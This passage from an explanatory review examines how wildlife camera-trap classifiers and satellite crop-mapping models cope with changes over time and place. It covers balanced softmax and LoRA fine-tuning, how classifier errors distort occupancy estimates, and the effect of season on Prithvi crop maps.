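where *s*<sub>c,j</sub> is the share of species *c* in period *j*. If deer fall from 80% of the photos to 20% and foxes make up the rest, that pair of periods contributes 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The maximum is 2, for periods with no species in common.

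Change over time is only part of the problem. Jeon and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning to train BioCLIP 2 on labelled photos from all periods at once, which largely removes the shift. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras.

Their recipe combines two changes. Balanced softmax alters the loss to allow for unequal numbers of photos. If *z*<sub>c</sub> is the model's raw score for species *c* and *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of training photos, the loss for a photo of species *y* is

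$$-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{z_c}}$$

Suppose the training set has 900 deer photos and 10 leopard photos. During training, these counts are factored into the probabilities, so equal raw scores for the two animals give a 99% probability of deer. To give a leopard photo even a 50% probability of being a leopard, the model must score leopard higher than deer by log 90, or about 4.5. The counts are left out when the model is in use, so it no longer favours deer just because they were common in training.

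The other change is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. For a matrix of 1,024 × 1,024 weights, LoRA adds the product of a 1,024 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 1,024 matrix. Training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of about a million, which makes it harder to lose abilities the model already had.

Balanced softmax and LoRA work much better together than alone. In a separate comparison on 20 cameras with training photos from all periods, ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the combination 90.3%.

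In the test on future periods, the recipe lowered accuracy at five of the 20 cameras. Accuracy fell by an average of 2 points at the six cameras where BioCLIP 2 was already most accurate, but rose by an average of 16 at the eight where it scored about 70% or less. A project should therefore measure the original model's accuracy on a labelled sample before deciding whether to update it.

A model's confidence is not a reliable basis for deciding whether to update it. BioCLIP 2's average confidence was only moderately correlated with its accuracy across cameras. Jeon and colleagues also tried to predict when an update would help, using either falling confidence or a growing difference between new and old photos, but both signals did about as well as random guessing.

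One early update may not be enough. At eight cameras that ran for more than a year, a model that stopped training after a quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% on later photos, compared with 76.2% for BioCLIP 2 without site training. A model that stopped after three quarters averaged 82.7%. Choosing an older version of the model for each new period could also help, since one winter may resemble the previous winter more than the autumn just before it. On 50 further cameras, this raised the average from 79.8% to 86.1%, but the researchers picked each version using the test labels, so a real project would gain less.

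#### Limits of the design

StreamTrap gives the model a list of the species to expect at each camera. On ten randomly chosen cameras, BioCLIP 2 scored 82.5% with the local list and 37.8% when it had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. With the recipe and past photos from the site, the score fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%. Local photos can apparently make up for much of the loss when a project doesn't have a good local list.

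The main test also leaves out species with fewer than ten photos in a period. Adding them lowered BioCLIP 2's score from 82.5% to 73.1% on the same ten cameras. The score of the model trained on all periods fell further, from 88.3% to 66.8%, below that of the original model. Training that improves recognition of common species can therefore worsen recognition of rare ones.

The test sets are balanced, with similar numbers of photos of each species, so they understate how often a model's labels for a rare species would be wrong in use. Suppose 98% of a camera's photos show deer and 2% show foxes, and a model recognises 90% of each. On a balanced test, 90% of its "fox" labels are correct. In 1,000 photos from the camera, it labels 18 of the 20 foxes correctly but also labels 98 deer as foxes, so only 16% of its "fox" labels are correct.

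StreamTrap keeps only photos in which MegaDetector found an animal with more than 80% confidence, which probably removes some of the hardest ones. Any overlap between these public datasets and BioCLIP 2's training images would also inflate its scores.

The argument for studying one site over time is convincing for permanent stations where people can label photos every month. But every camera is new at first, and some never collect enough photos to train on. *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images* (Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues, 2026) uses photos from a Kenyan survey that lasted less than two months. For a survey that short, accuracy at a new camera is still the more useful measure.

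### Whether errors change ecological estimates

Ecologists often use species labels to estimate occupancy, the share of sites that a species uses. A camera may fail to record an animal that is there, so an occupancy model estimates two probabilities: *ψ*, that the species uses a site, and *p*, that the camera records it there during one survey period. The probability of no record in *J* periods is

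$$(1-\psi)+\psi(1-p)^J$$

The first term covers sites that the species doesn't use, and the second covers sites where the camera missed it every time. If *ψ* is 0.4, *p* is 0.3 and there are five periods, the probability of no detections at a site is 0.67. The cameras would record the species at 33% of the sites, and the model would correct the estimate to 40%.

The standard model makes no such correction for false records. Suppose a camera takes 500 photos at a site without rabbits, and the classifier has a 0.5% chance of labeling each photo as a rabbit. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rabbit record is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or 92%. Missed photos do much less harm. If rabbits appear in ten photos at another site and the classifier misses half of all rabbit photos, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.1%.

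Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues found this kind of error in Doñana National Park in Spain (*Essential tools but overlooked bias*, 2025). They used photos from 35 cameras to compare occupancy estimates based on experts' labels with estimates based on labels from volunteers and two classifiers.

| Animal | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
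| Wild boar | 90% | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Badger | 76% | 83% | 54% | 69% |
| Rabbits and hares | 24% | 17% | 55% | 76% |

The classifiers correctly estimated the range of deer, which are almost everywhere, but greatly exaggerated the range of rabbits and hares. Rabbits are the main prey of the endangered Iberian lynx, so a manager who trusted these figures might think the lynx had much more food than it does. About 70% of the training images for EfficientNet came from the same study area, so classification errors can distort an estimate even in a place that the training data covers well.

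Santoro and colleagues also simulated surveys with different error rates. Precision had by far the strongest effect on error in the occupancy estimates, more than 20 times that of an equal change in recall. When precision was low, estimates were worse for species that were easier to detect, because more detections meant more false ones spread across the sites.

A study by Washington State University and Google, reported in Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026), had more favourable results. The researchers used SpeciesNet without human review on photos from Washington state, Montana and Guatemala. Conclusions about where animals live, and which environmental features matter to them, agreed with those from expert labels in about 85–90% of cases. The automatic process took days, while labelling by hand usually took the team six or seven months.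 The study covered only some of the species in the photos, and rare or easily confused animals remained a problem. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), a summary of the same work, adds that the automatic labels recovered many of the relationships between species and conditions such as elevation.

The same SpeciesNet named the species in little more than half of Fergus's African photos. The two results are compatible if SpeciesNet is as cautious in the Americas as it was in Africa. In an occupancy analysis, a broad label counts as a missed photo, which the analysis can tolerate, but a wrong species would create a false record. For an alert system, avoiding missed photos matters more than avoiding wrong labels, because a single photo of an elephant may be the only chance to send a warning.

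Earlier studies also disagree about whether automatic labels give reliable ecological results. On new data from Central Africa, *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data* (2021) found that results from automatic labels could match those from expert labels for the number of species, the daily activity of four species and the occupancy of three out of four. *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference about predator-prey co-occurrence* (2022) reached similar ecological conclusions from automatic and true labels, even though its classifier was only average. But *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring* (Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues, 2023) got wrong occupancy estimates despite high classification accuracy. Accepting only labels with at least 95% confidence did not consistently help. The estimates were reliable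 when the program only filtered out empty photos and people named the species, which still reduced the work by 97.7%.

Bevan and colleagues help to explain why a classifier's accuracy doesn't always predict the error in ecological estimates based on its labels. They trained classifiers on photos from 176 cameras in Kenya and 148 in Nepal, and made some of them worse by adding wrong labels or removing training photos. The number of species the classifiers found at each camera stayed close to the experts' count even when up to 10% of the training labels were wrong or half the training photos were removed. Estimates for single species were less reliable. The classifiers usually reproduced the finding that elephants and zebras in Kenya keep away from buildings and farms, but not the same finding for eland. Many also showed Grant's gazelle living closer to people than the expert labels did, probably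 because they confused it with the much more common Thomson's gazelle.

Across these experiments, a classifier's accuracy was only weakly related to the error in its occupancy results, and with wrong training labels the two were unrelated. A higher macro F1 on iWildCam therefore doesn't guarantee better ecological results. Bevan and colleagues note that a benchmark like iWildCam would have made their analysis difficult because it lacks a uniform survey design and detailed site information. They tested their classifiers at cameras that had supplied training photos, and suggest that a small training set could do more harm at new cameras.

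Discarding uncertain photos can also create bias. In *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) warn that this happens when low confidence is correlated with what the study measures. If a classifier is less confident about thin deer than fat ones, keeping only its confident answers makes the herd look healthier than it is. Their statistical model keeps every confidence score and uses human labels to estimate how reliable the scores are. They applied it to the body condition of deer in North Carolina, using AI scores for 104,464 photos and 92 scores from people. *A classification-occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* (2025) addresses the false positives that inflate occupancy estimates.

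Human labels also contain errors. In *Man versus machine* (2024), a study of cameras connected to a mobile network, the AI was more accurate than the people it replaced. *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation* (2020) found that people made mistakes when telling individual snow leopards apart, which inflated the population count. Since both sets of labels can contain errors, a project can compare them by running its own analysis on both for a sample of sites.

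### Satellite maps outside the benchmark

FMoW-WILDS is in some ways harder than real mapping work. Its standard models get one small colour image, while a mapping agency can use several dates and infrared bands. Christie and colleagues' model did better when it combined all the views of a site. An agency can also merge categories it doesn't need to separate, and it has no reason to train only on images from before 2013.

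In other ways the benchmark is easier than real use. The dataset provides a box around each building or field, and it excludes the cloudiest images and places that fit none of the 62 categories. The training set includes images from nearly every country. The newest images date from 2017, so the scores don't directly measure performance on later construction or images from newer satellites.

*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with several of the advantages missing from FMoW. Prithvi-EO-2.0 is a large model that NASA and IBM pretrained on satellite images. Its crop-mapping version was trained on about 5,000 American samples and uses images from three dates, in six colour bands, to sort land into 13 classes. The researchers applied this version without further training to 37 areas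 in 12 countries and compared the results with official or regional maps.

| Region | Areas | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Gain in accuracy from merging classes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 64.6% | 33.6% | 2.0 |
| South America | 7 | 55.2% | 18.8% | 11.1 |
| Canada | 9 | 45.7% | 16.2% | 19.2 |
| Europe | 9 | 40.2% | 24.5% | 4.0 |

Kolluru and colleagues describe this as a decline with distance from the training data. By distance they mean differences in crops, seasons and class definitions, not kilometres, since Canada did worse than South America. The ranking of regions also depends on the score used. Europe has the lowest accuracy but the second-highest macro F1, because the model fails on all but the few land types that dominate the Canadian areas, which lowers Canada's macro F1. Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference maps, which are also imperfect.

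Images from several dates help only if they fall in the right part of the year. At eight places, the researchers compared images from the local growing season with images from outside it. Accuracy was lower with the out-of-season images at all eight, falling from 84.4% to 35.9% in Kearney, Nebraska, and from 76.1% to 10.2% in Urbana, Illinois. They conclude that much of the decline between continents comes from badly timed images. The experiment shows that timing matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the decline timing explains. Even with images from the right season, accuracy averaged 68.7% at the four American places and 58.1% at the other four.

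The model's confidence was a poor warning of its errors. In Urbana it fell only from 78% to 57%, while accuracy dropped to 10%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, gave a better signal. The researchers ran the model 20 times with dropout and measured how widely its averaged prediction was spread over the classes. This spread increased at all eight places when the season was wrong.

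Merging the classes the model most often confused, such as forest and wetland, raised accuracy by 8.4 points on average. Merging can never lower accuracy, so the size of the gain matters more than its existence. The simpler map is less useful to anyone who needs to tell those classes apart.

Timing may matter less for FMoW. Crops differ mainly in how they grow over the year, and their F1 outside the growing season was 12–19% of its normal value. Land types such as open water and built-up land kept 66–93% of their normal F1. Most FMoW categories are buildings and other structures, which should depend less on the season, although "crop field" is an exception.

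Errors in a map also change the areas that people calculate from it. If a crop covers a share *s* of the land, and the model finds a share *r* of it and wrongly adds a share *f* of all other land, then

$$\text{mapped share} = r\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

With *s* = 5%, *r* = 80% and *f* = 5%, the map shows the crop on 8.75% of the land. The map is 94% accurate, yet it overstates the crop's area by 75%. In Urbana, the badly timed map wrongly labeled 28% of the area as idle cropland, and it labeled no idle cropland correctly. A water or food agency that added up such figures would base its plans on overestimated areas.

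Kolluru and colleagues cite earlier work in which adapting a crop model to a new region typically took about 3,000 labelled samples per class. An agency can find out whether a map is good enough to use by checking only a few hundred randomly chosen points. It can then use the errors it finds to correct the area totals without retraining the model.
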